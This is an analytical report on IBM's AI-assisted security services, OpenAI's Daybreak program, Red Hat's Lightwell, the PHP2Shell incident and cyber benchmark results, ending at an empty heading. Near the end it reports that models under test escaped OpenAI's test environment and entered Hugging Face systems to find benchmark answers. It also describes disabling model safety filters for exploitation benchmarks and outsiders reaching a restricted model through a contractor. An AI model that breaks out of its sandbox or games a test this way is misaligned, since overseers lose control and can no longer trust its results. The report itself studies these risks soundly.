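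OpenAI shares some of these worries, at least in its public statements. It said in June that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet it approves every partner and can refuse any of them. Having several partners helps customers, who can choose between IBM and Accenture, for example, but both firms would depend on OpenAI. IBM is less exposed than some because its consulting platform isn't tied to one company's models.

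R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that tiered access favors some defenders over others and tends to disadvantage smaller ones. OpenAI replies that it keeps widening access. By early September it had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces and promised subsidized access for defenders with few resources. A company can also apply for Daybreak directly, without going through IBM, for internal work.

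This answers the objection better for Blue than for Red, because individuals can apply for Blue but OpenAI accepts only organizations for Red. A small firm may also struggle to show that it needs Red's more permissive models. If it can't, its remaining option is to hire a partner that has them. That is better than no access, but the firm has to pay the partner and learns only what the partner chooses to report.

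The objection with the clearest precedent is that someone could misuse the models through a partner. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that they used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web. The group seems to have done little harm, but the case shows that outsiders can bypass vetting through a supplier's staff. Large consulting firms have many employees and subcontractors, so the contract rule limiting access to people who need it matters a great deal, as does its enforcement.

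OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the company's measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", only to reduce the risk enough to justify wider access. OpenAI also acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry a risk of misalignment, in which the model acts in ways nobody intended. Vetting partners doesn't reduce that risk, but technical limits, such as the read-only access that IBM promises, help reduce it.

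## How the service fits with IBM's other security work

IBM's June service can only read a client's code, so someone else has to repair the flaws it finds. IBM had announced four other security efforts in the previous ten weeks, and most of them include some kind of repair. The June service adds a way to use a frontier model to examine applications a client has written for itself.

### The April assessment and Autonomous Security

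On April 15, IBM (2026) announced an assessment of how well a company could withstand attackers who use frontier models. IBM Consulting and its technology partners look for security gaps, weak policies and routes an attacker could take, then give the client a ranked list of measures. The list includes temporary safeguards for flaws that have no software fix yet. For instance, a company might block outside traffic to an old server until the vendor releases a patch. The assessment covers a company's security as a whole, and IBM doesn't mention reading the source code of individual applications.

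IBM introduced Autonomous Security on the same day. The service uses AI agents that work across a client's existing security tools from any vendor. IBM now describes it as having three parts: the Autonomous Risk Governance Orchestrator assesses risk and compliance, the Autonomous Defense Agents enforce security policies, and the Autonomous Threat Operations Machine investigates and responds to attacks. If a laptop appears to be under an intruder's control, the agents can recommend disconnecting it from the network, or disconnect it themselves if that is one of the service's predefined responses.

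In April IBM said that Autonomous Security "helps automate vulnerability remediation", but most of the actions it described change security settings or contain an attack without changing the flawed code. These actions can still be very useful while a company waits for a patch. Hughes told IBM's in-house publication in May that defense "won't be simply a question of waiting for a patch to appear", because existing controls also have to work faster. IBM's current page refers clients to Lightwell for patches, which wasn't public until six weeks after the April announcement.

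### Project Glasswing and IBM's own software

On May 19, IBM (2026) announced that it was a member of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders. IBM uses the program to find and fix flaws in its own products and in widely used open-source software, and shares what it learns with other members. IBM security executive Jamie Thomas writes in *Putting frontier AI to work to strengthen defenses* that the company has applied Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models across its defenses. IBM's customers benefit indirectly, when they install a product that IBM has made safer.

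Rob Thomas, IBM's software chief, said IBM was helping clients assess their exposure and "separately" hardening its own products through Glasswing. So IBM didn't say in May that it could use Anthropic's restricted model on a client's code. OpenAI's partner program does allow that use, which is probably a large part of why IBM joined a second program a month later.

IBM already had an AI product for code that clients write. Concert Secure Coder, part of its Concert software, works inside a developer's code editor, where it ranks risks by their effect on the business and generates fixes as the developer works. This is useful for new code, but a large company also has a lot of code that its developers finished years ago and rarely open. The June service suits that older code better because it starts from the code repositories.

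### How Lightwell gets a flaw fixed

Project Lightwell, which IBM (2026) and Red Hat announced on May 28, deals with open-source components. As the Black Duck audit showed, companies are slow to install new versions of these components, and they often have a reason. Suppose a bank runs version 2 of a library, and the maintainers fix a flaw only in version 5, which also changes functions that the bank's software relies on. To get the fix, the bank would have to rewrite part of its application and retest all of it. Lightwell's engineers instead add the fix to version 2, a practice called backporting. At the launch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported IBM's claim that this would spare customers the upgrade.

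The center of the project is a clearinghouse, an intermediary that takes in reports of flaws, organizes the repairs and controls when the news gets out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* gives the most detailed account of how it works. Together with IBM's own description, the process is as follows:

1. A client reports, in confidence, a flaw in a particular version of an open-source package.
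2. Red Hat checks how serious the flaw is, whether it affects that version and what kind of fix it needs.
3. Engineers write a patch for exactly that version with the help of AI. People test and validate AI-generated patches before any customer receives them, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*.
4. Red Hat consults the "upstream" project, meaning the one that publishes the original component, to make sure the fix is technically acceptable there.
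5. Red Hat builds the corrected package on its own systems and signs it digitally, so that a client can confirm where it came from.
6. The client takes the package from Lightwell's repository and installs it.
7. Red Hat submits the fix upstream, where the maintainers decide whether to include it for everyone.

The clearinghouse can hold all this under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Without an embargo, a report could alert attackers to a flaw before anyone can fix it.

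The client remains responsible for step 6. Lightwell can save a company the work of writing a patch and much of the work of adapting to a new version, but a bank, for example, will still want to test the corrected package in its own application before relying on it.

### Lightwell's size and growth

IBM and Red Hat said they would commit $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Lightwell. They named eleven early adopters, all financial companies, including JPMorganChase, Visa and Goldman Sachs. IBM didn't say how many years the spending would cover or how many of the engineers would work on Lightwell full time.

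A rough calculation suggests that many of them won't, or that the $5 billion leaves out much of their pay. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes a study, published by IBM and Red Hat on October 15, with a cost estimate that works out at $125 per engineering hour. At that rate, $5 billion buys 40 million hours, or about one year of full-time work for 20,000 people. The headcount probably includes many engineers who already maintained open-source software for the two companies.

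Lightwell launched commercially on July 8 with more than 6,500 corrected packages, according to IBM (2026). IBM sells access in two tiers. Lightwell Network gives subscribers the library of corrected packages. Clearinghouse Premier also lets them report flaws and request fixes for the versions they run, and IBM at first limited it to financial companies. On August 4, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nongovernmental organizations and think tanks, all in the United States.

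By then the library held more than 8,000 package versions, with fixes for 64 previously undisclosed flaws. A package that Lightwell corrects in ten versions presumably counts ten times. IBM and Red Hat expect the library to grow to millions, which is easier to imagine for versions than for separate packages. IBM itself uses about 62,000 open-source packages.

In its latest count, on October 6, IBM (2026) reported that Lightwell had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. That is at least six times the August figure, if IBM counted both the same way. IBM did not break the total down by severity, but it stressed that AI agents can combine several lower-risk weaknesses into a serious attack, so some of the 400 may be minor on their own. Clearinghouse Premier opened to all companies the same day, and Red Hat now also sells Lightwell Network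 through Amazon's cloud marketplace.

A company that mostly uses languages other than Java should ask what the library contains. IBM said in July that the launch catalog covered "major ecosystems, including Java and Python". But *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) lists Python, JavaScript and .NET as languages still to come, and IBM's *Lightwell* (2026) also describes Python as a planned expansion, with Java as the first focus. The most likely explanation is that the catalog has some Python packages but does not yet cover Python systematically.

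### What "building on Lightwell" means

IBM's later documents are also evidence against Reuters' interpretation of "building on" to mean that the June service runs on Lightwell. Lightwell doesn't need access to a client's own source code, as IBM told universities in August, but the June service can't work without it. Lightwell customers subscribe to a library of corrected packages, while IBM's consultants operate the June service for each client.

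One connection between the service and Lightwell is OpenAI's models, which IBM also plans to use for code review and remediation in Lightwell. In July, IBM described Lightwell's engine as a mix of frontier and open models but didn't name them, so it isn't public whether they already included OpenAI's.

The other connection is that Lightwell can repair some of the flaws OpenAI's models find. On the August version of OpenAI's partner page, IBM said it could help clients understand attack scenarios, including those in software supply chains that Lightwell supports. Red Hat said that its developers and maintainers got AI-based defensive tools through the program, and that it could pass what they learned to Lightwell, which would turn it into production-ready fixes. Red Hat's statement is clearer, but it concerns flaws that its own people find. Neither company described how flaws found through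 IBM's client service would reach the Lightwell clearinghouse.

Hughes (2026) came close to describing such a route on July 8, in *IBM Security Services Helps Enterprises Operationalize Lightwell and Strengthen Cyber Resilience*. He wrote that IBM's consultants use AI-powered scanning to find vulnerabilities and hidden dependencies, which prepares a client to act on Lightwell's recommendations. A dependency is a component that a program needs to run, and a company that doesn't know it has one won't look for the patch. Hughes named OpenAI as one of several partners in IBM's wider security work and mentioned one client, an unnamed US department store chain. He didn't mention the June service, although it would fit his description.

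"Building on" probably describes a strategy. Lightwell addresses open-source code, and the June service extends the effort to the code that clients write. Suppose the service examines an insurer's claims system and finds two flaws, one in the insurer's own code and one in an open-source library. The insurer's developers have to fix the first without Lightwell's help. If the insurer subscribes to Clearinghouse Premier, it can report the second and wait for a corrected package. Otherwise, it has to go to the library's maintainers.

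### Who does the fixing

The division of labor differs a good deal between IBM's offers, and the word "remediation" covers several kinds of work.

| Offer, with date in 2026 | What it examines | Who makes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment (April 15) | The client's security as a whole | The client, following IBM's recommendations |
| Autonomous Security (April 15) | Running systems and software exposures | AI agents change settings and contain attacks; IBM refers clients to Lightwell for patches |
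| Glasswing work (May 19) | IBM's products and open-source software | IBM, which also sends fixes to open-source projects |
| Concert Secure Coder (May 19) | Code as a developer writes it | The software generates a fix; the developer presumably accepts or rejects it |
| Lightwell (May 28) | Open-source components | IBM and Red Hat engineers write the patch; the client installs it |
| Application security service (June 22) | The client's own applications | The client's developers, or someone else the client hires |

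The last row may be less strict in practice. OpenAI said in August that its partners can help with remediation "depending on the engagement", so a client could presumably hire IBM's consultants to write the fixes under a separate contract. The consultants would then need permission to change the code, and the client would lose the protection of read-only access. It would be sensible to have one team or system find the flaws and another write the changes, and to have the client's own developers approve each change.

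The August 13 partnership could extend the use of OpenAI's models further from finding flaws toward fixing them. IBM and OpenAI plan to combine the models with Autonomous Security to address application flaws and other risks. In the June service, a model's mistake produces a wrong report, which a person can discard. Agents in Autonomous Security can disable accounts and block connections, so a mistake there could lock employees out of a system they need. IBM hasn't said whether OpenAI's models would choose such actions or only supply analysis to the agents that do. It also hasn't given a date for the combined service.

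The partnership also gives IBM's consultants Codex, which can write and change software. IBM presents it as a tool for modernizing old applications and speeding up development. Modernization often removes vulnerabilities, for example when a team replaces a component that nobody maintains. But it is slower and more expensive than patching, and few companies would rebuild an application to fix one flaw.

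### Why IBM uses several AI suppliers

Jamie Thomas describes IBM's practice as a "multi-model approach" in which the company judges tools by their effectiveness, governance and risk controls, and combines AI models with ordinary scanners. IBM has used Anthropic's Mythos Preview in its own defenses and OpenAI's models in the service for clients. It wants its own coding assistant, IBM Bob, to automate testing so that fixes can go out faster. Red Hat is similarly joining both OpenAI's Daybreak and Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to protect open-source software.

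A company with more than one supplier can keep working if one suspends its access. Models also vary in how many real bugs they miss, as the Tencent study showed, so a second model might catch some that the first misses. That works only if IBM runs both on the same code, which it hasn't said it does in the June service.

IBM may also be less free to switch than the phrase suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI each set terms for their restricted models, and permission to use one inside IBM doesn't necessarily cover client work. Buyers also can't easily check whether IBM chose well, because it hasn't published the evaluations it uses to compare the tools.

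### Praise and doubts about Lightwell

Analysts mostly accept the reasoning behind Lightwell. theCUBE Research argues that AI now finds flaws so quickly that it is far too dangerous to scan occasionally, wait for maintainers and patch when convenient. The October study by IBM and Red Hat cites outside research on how slowly flaws are fixed. Serious flaws in applications and their interfaces took about 55 days to fix on average, according to Kumari. A separate study found that it took 358 days to fix half of the flaws in third-party components.

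Ashley (2026) argues in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B* that Lightwell is less about AI than about extending a business Red Hat already knows. He writes for Futurum, a research firm that discloses work with the companies it discusses. For decades Red Hat has taken free software, backported fixes to the versions companies run, certified the result and charged for support. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, told ITPro that Lightwell "scales this exact model". Red Hat's record with Linux is an advantage, but it chose which packages went into its Linux products, while Lightwell has to deal with whatever its customers use.

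Ashley considers the eleven financial companies perhaps the strongest sign that the idea is sound, because they have large security teams and wouldn't hand over such work lightly. Their participation suggests demand, but it doesn't show that the fixes work, since the companies joined before there was a product and IBM's announcements give no results from any of them.

His first doubt is that Lightwell could split open source in two, with certified packages for those who pay and unsupported ones for everyone else. IBM answers with what it calls an "upstream-always" model, in which Red Hat submits security fixes to the original project. The offer to universities and charities also helps, but it covers only selected American institutions. The upstream policy is the better answer, though maintainers may decline a fix, especially one for an old version they no longer support, and an abandoned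 project has nobody to accept it. According to Rudra, Premier subscribers also learn of flaws before they become public. Some secrecy is unavoidable while engineers prepare a patch, but if subscribers can install it before the upstream project releases its own, everyone else stays exposed for longer.

Ashley also worries about placing so much trust in one intermediary. IBM and Red Hat sign their packages and supply a list of each package's contents. A signature proves who built a package, but not that the fix is correct or that the builder's systems were secure. In one example from the two companies' own October study, attackers got into the build system of Ultralytics, an open-source computer vision project, in December 2024 and put malicious code into four official releases. A build system that supplies many of the world's largest banks would be a much more valuable target. A successful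 attack on Lightwell could reach all of its customers at once, though subscribers may well be safer overall, because Red Hat has long experience of protecting such systems and many small projects have far weaker defenses.

Ashley calls the economics fragile. Thousands of companies now check and fix the same flaws separately, and Lightwell saves money only if enough of them share the cost. IBM and Red Hat, which sell Lightwell, used a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool for exchanging data between Java programs, to study how large the saving could be. They estimated that 285,000 applications could use a vulnerable version, and that fixing them separately would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. A shared patch would save less than that, because each company would still have to find the affected applications, test the patch and install it.

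The most serious long-term doubt may be whether companies will need an intermediary at all. If an AI agent can backport a patch cheaply inside each company, there is less reason to pool the work. Rob Thomas said in July that Lightwell takes "scale most organizations don't have". Most organizations don't have 20,000 engineers, but AI may reduce the number the job requires. Lightwell would still have its relationships with maintainers and its embargoes, and a bank could still hold its supplier responsible for a bad patch. Customers may value these advantages more than the patches, particularly in industries where regulators ask who checked the software.

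## Evidence that attackers work at machine speed

Hughes's case for the June service depends on the claim that attackers already use AI to probe for flaws and exploit them "at machine speed". The phrase has no agreed meaning. The closest measure is time to exploit, which runs from the day a flaw or its fix becomes public to the first attack that uses the flaw. If AI is making attackers faster, this time should be falling, and investigators should be finding signs of AI in the attacks.

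### How soon attackers use a flaw

Hughes gave the most dramatic figure in May, when he told IBM's in-house publication that the average time to exploit a published flaw had fallen in a year from 23 days to nine hours, "using some of these frontier models". He named no source or sample, and it is unclear whether nine hours is how long attackers took in real incidents or how long a model took to build a working attack in a test.

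Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has a better documented figure. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average used a flaw a week before its patch came out.

A negative average is weak evidence of how fast attackers react to news of a flaw, because many of the flaws are zero-days, which attackers knew about before the news came out. A few zero-days can also lower the average a lot. If attackers exploit three flaws 3, 5 and 10 days after the patch and a fourth 46 days before it, the average is minus seven days.

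Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* describes a flaw in SAP's business software that at least four groups probably exploited before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Six more groups exploited it afterward. Prompt patching would have protected a company only from the later six.

Neither Hughes's figure nor Mandiant's fits IBM's June service very well. Nobody publishes the flaws in an insurer's private claims system, so there is no disclosure date to count from. For that kind of code, the important measure is how soon an attacker can find an unreported flaw, which neither figure gives.

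### What investigators found in 2025

IBM's security research and response team, X-Force, publishes a yearly report that draws on incident response work, penetration tests and the dark web. Exploited flaws were the leading cause of the incidents X-Force saw in 2025, at 40% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *44% Surge in App Exploits as AI Speeds Up Cyber-Attacks, IBM Finds*. X-Force also saw a 44% rise in attacks that began by exploiting an application that anyone on the internet can reach.

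In its press release, IBM (2026) attributes this 44% rise largely to missing authentication controls and "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery." The highlights of IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) instead attribute it to more supply-chain attacks, in which intruders get in through software or suppliers that a company relies on. Both explanations could be partly right, but IBM doesn't say how much of the rise it attributes to AI, and the highlights don't give the number of cases behind the percentage.

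The number of active ransomware groups rose from 73 to 109, according to the same highlights. IBM attributes the increase to criminals reusing leaked tools and following established methods, which doesn't require AI.

In the report's summary, IBM makes a more modest claim than Hughes did in June. It says AI "has not changed playbooks" but has made attackers much faster and more efficient. It also says basic lapses, such as weak authentication and badly configured access controls, are far easier to exploit than anything novel. A company with those problems should probably fix them before paying for a frontier model to review its code.

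Mandiant's data come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the entry route, and exploits have been the most common route for six years in a row. In the Asia-Pacific region, the share of exploits fell from 64% to 33% in a year. These shares depend heavily on which victims call which firm, so the rise IBM saw may not hold for companies in general.

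Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. This judgment deserves more weight than a vendor's warning would, because Google, like IBM, sells defenses against AI-assisted attacks and would have gained from the opposite conclusion.

One Mandiant finding does describe literal machine speed. Some criminal groups specialize in breaking in and then hand the access to a second group, which might deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Mandiant, this is because the first group often installs the second group's malware automatically. Ordinary scripts can do this, and criminals had them long before language models.

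Both datasets end in December 2025, and the models that worry IBM most came later, so they can't rule out a change in 2026.

### How attackers have used AI

In most of the documented cases, AI speeds up a familiar tactic. Kutscher describes two families of malware that query a language model while they run, which helps them avoid detection. Another password-stealing program looks for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and uses them to search for configuration files. Mandiant also reports that attackers use language models to write more personal and convincing messages to their targets.

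According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes real incidents in which state-backed groups used AI for partly autonomous attacks, whereas the 2025 edition treated the risk as largely hypothetical. An agent that carries out most steps of an attack can work through the night and on many targets at once, which is much closer to what Hughes describes. But it can do all this with known flaws and stolen passwords.

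The evidence that AI can find new flaws comes mainly from defenders and AI companies. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with a similar model could presumably do the same.

### How much Claude Mythos Preview changed

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) is the most useful check on such claims because its publisher, Epoch AI, is a research group that doesn't sell security. The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

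For exploitation, the researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some skeptics had seen no leap over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they looked at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one entire simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had ever completed it.

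It is less clear how much newer models help find flaws in practice. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for its model, and companies that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an older model.

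The best evidence that Mythos Preview is not much better than earlier tools at finding flaws comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, so Mythos Preview would probably find more flaws in an ordinary company's code. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false positives and better judgment of severity.

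The clearer improvement is in exploitation, which matters for Hughes's argument because a model that can reliably turn a published flaw into a working attack gives companies less time to install the patch. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. An attacker targeting a private application still has to find a flaw in it first, usually without access to the source code. IBM's service can read the code, which gives the defender an advantage.

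### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) says every installation serving web requests was at risk.

The timeline below combines three accounts. @IT's Japanese report, *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, covers PHP's own review of the events. Fastly, which sells website protection, adds traffic data in *PHP2Shell*. The October 17 entry comes secondhand from a web host's blog post, *php2shell PHP Flaw*.

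| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees signs of the first flaw, but the team can't agree on a fix |
| August 11, 2026 | Calif, a security company, reports a working attack; OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| August 24 and September 18 | Wiz, another security company, and then OpenAI report further routes of attack |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempted attack on its decoy servers |
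| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers leak online |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases a patched version too early |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than first planned |

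Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 21 rather than wait for the patch, according to Scribner's *Black October* (2026). The sites included those of London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services, as well as parts of Wikipedia, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its own advice. The EU's cybersecurity team had told organizations to consider isolating any application they couldn't patch immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

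The feared mass attack had not happened by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a research lab had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks, but these were against decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

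Later reports were only slightly worse. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempts and a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. In one case, an attacker got from such a firewall into a network affiliated with the US government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start*. According to the same article, one form of the attack can read passwords from a server's memory without leaving malicious files behind, so the real number of victims may be higher. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes the attack as ravaging servers, which goes well beyond the confirmed cases. In December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency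 or "mass hysteria".

The case gives Hughes some support. About 13 hours after the leak, and ten hours before the fix, someone was scanning the internet with a tool named after the flaws. Two teams also reported the same cause on the same day, after human developers had left it unresolved for two years. If two groups of defenders can find a flaw at the same time, an attacker searching the same public code might well find it too. The attempt Amazon recorded on October 17 may mean an attacker already had, although it could also have come from an earlier leak.

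But the people known to have used AI here were defenders, and a consultant quoted by ITPro says that a human at Calif chose where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. There is no public evidence that AI wrote the attackers' tools. About a third of the early scanning that Fastly stored was labeled as defensive, for example as an authorized check. Such labels are easy to fake, but some were surely accurate, so a count of requests overstates the number of attackers.

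The small number of break-ins is hard to interpret. Some experts told ITPro that the threat was overblown because the attack is much harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration. That is probably part of the reason. Many organizations also patched within hours or went offline, so the alarm may have helped prevent break-ins.

Repair was slow even after the discovery. PHP made the fix its top priority on August 11 and released it 71 days later. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. @IT reports that its staff had to work through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports. Companies also seem to be getting slower at installing patches. The median time rose from 32 to 43 days in the latest Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual industry study, according to *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital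 Vulnerabilities* in The Costa Rica News.

IBM's June service would have offered limited help in October, because these flaws were in PHP itself and not in a client's own code. A client needed an accurate list of its PHP servers that day and people ready to update them.

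## Test results for the OpenAI models

On June 22, OpenAI published its models' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known security flaw, ExploitGym whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack, and SEC-bench Pro whether it can find a flaw in a very large program. All three use real flaws that developers have since fixed in open-source software.

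### How the three benchmarks work

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that uses fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs and recording those that expose a flaw. In the main task, the model gets the source code from before the repair, a working copy of the program, and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt succeeds if the input sets off a memory-error check in the old version but not in the repaired one.

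This rule leaves little room for dispute, but the description reveals a lot about the flaw, including its type and rough location. When the researchers withheld the description from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. The lower figure may slightly understate the model's ability, because finding a different real flaw didn't count.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after CyberGym. It gives the model source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. The test system contains a secret value that only such an attack can reach, and an AI judge checks that the model used the assigned flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the kernel, or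 core, of the Linux operating system.

In the main run, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks (13.4%) within the two-hour limit, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157. The researchers had switched off standard defenses that make attacks harder on real computers. When they switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 21 and Mythos Preview on 45. An ExploitGym score therefore overstates how often a model could break into a well-protected system. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

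*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a real search for flaws. It uses 344 flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey, which is Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 137 in the Linux kernel. The model is told which parts of the source code to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error it causes, but gets no description of the flaw itself. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it may not use fuzzing. An AI judge then compares the input's effects on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58.4%). It solved 77% of the Linux tasks, but fewer than half of the tasks for each browser engine.

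### The June scores and the model IBM could use

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The best result in the 2025 CyberGym study was 22%, on a sample of 300 tasks. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. On SEC-bench Pro, they scored 69.8% and 63.1%, respectively.

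The June terms gave partners GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, so the lower score in each pair is the relevant one for IBM's service, not the 85.6% that OpenAI published in the post launching the partner program. On CyberGym the gap is small, about 57 tasks out of 1,507. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber solved about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.5, which would matter if IBM validates flaws by building working attacks. IBM may well be using a newer model by now.

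Benchmark scores also depend on whether the model is allowed to finish the task. In the ExploitGym study, Wang and colleagues used Trusted Access to switch off OpenAI's filters. When they switched them back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress toward an attack in the rest. A partner with the same permissions as the researchers should avoid most of these blocks, but a partner with stricter filters would get far worse results than the benchmark score.

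### Scores since June

The June scores are now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI has released several stronger models. The table gives the results on the two harder benchmarks. OpenAI left CyberGym out of its score tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, probably because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum.

| Published in 2026 | Model | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
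| Academic papers | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 58.4% |
| June 22 | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | 63.1% |
| June 22 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | 69.8% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9% in two hours, 33.7% in six | 71.2% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 79.1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| November 5 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | Not given |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Not given |

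The July scores are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the September scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the November scores from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

Each new generation is clearly better than the last, but only scores from the same date are safe to compare. GPT-5.5's score on SEC-bench Pro fell by 17 points in 17 days. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% in November, lower than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June, even though OpenAI had tested both on ExploitGym and reported in August that the newer model did better.

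In a preview of its GPT-5.6 safety report, OpenAI warns that its comparisons use recent versions of older models, whose scores "may vary slightly" from earlier scores. A 17-point drop is more than slight, so the test conditions probably changed too. The time limit affects scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol's July results show, and so does the rule for counting successes. In the academic ExploitGym study, GPT-5.5 reached the secret value in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a flaw other than the assigned one. Counting those 90 would have raised its score from 13.4% to 23.4%.

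By August, OpenAI had also moved the ExploitGym benchmark to a new, more isolated software setup. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that a few weeks earlier, models under test had escaped OpenAI's test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, while looking for ExploitGym solutions. A model that finds the solutions this way can score well without showing that it can do the work.

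A general model may suit IBM's kind of work better than a specialized cyber model. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym but did worse on an internal OpenAI test that is probably the closest of OpenAI's tests to IBM's service. In that test, the model gets open-ended instructions to search a code repository and report what it finds. Models score points for severe flaws that someone can act on, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed.

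That may have changed with the next generation. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

### Tests by outsiders

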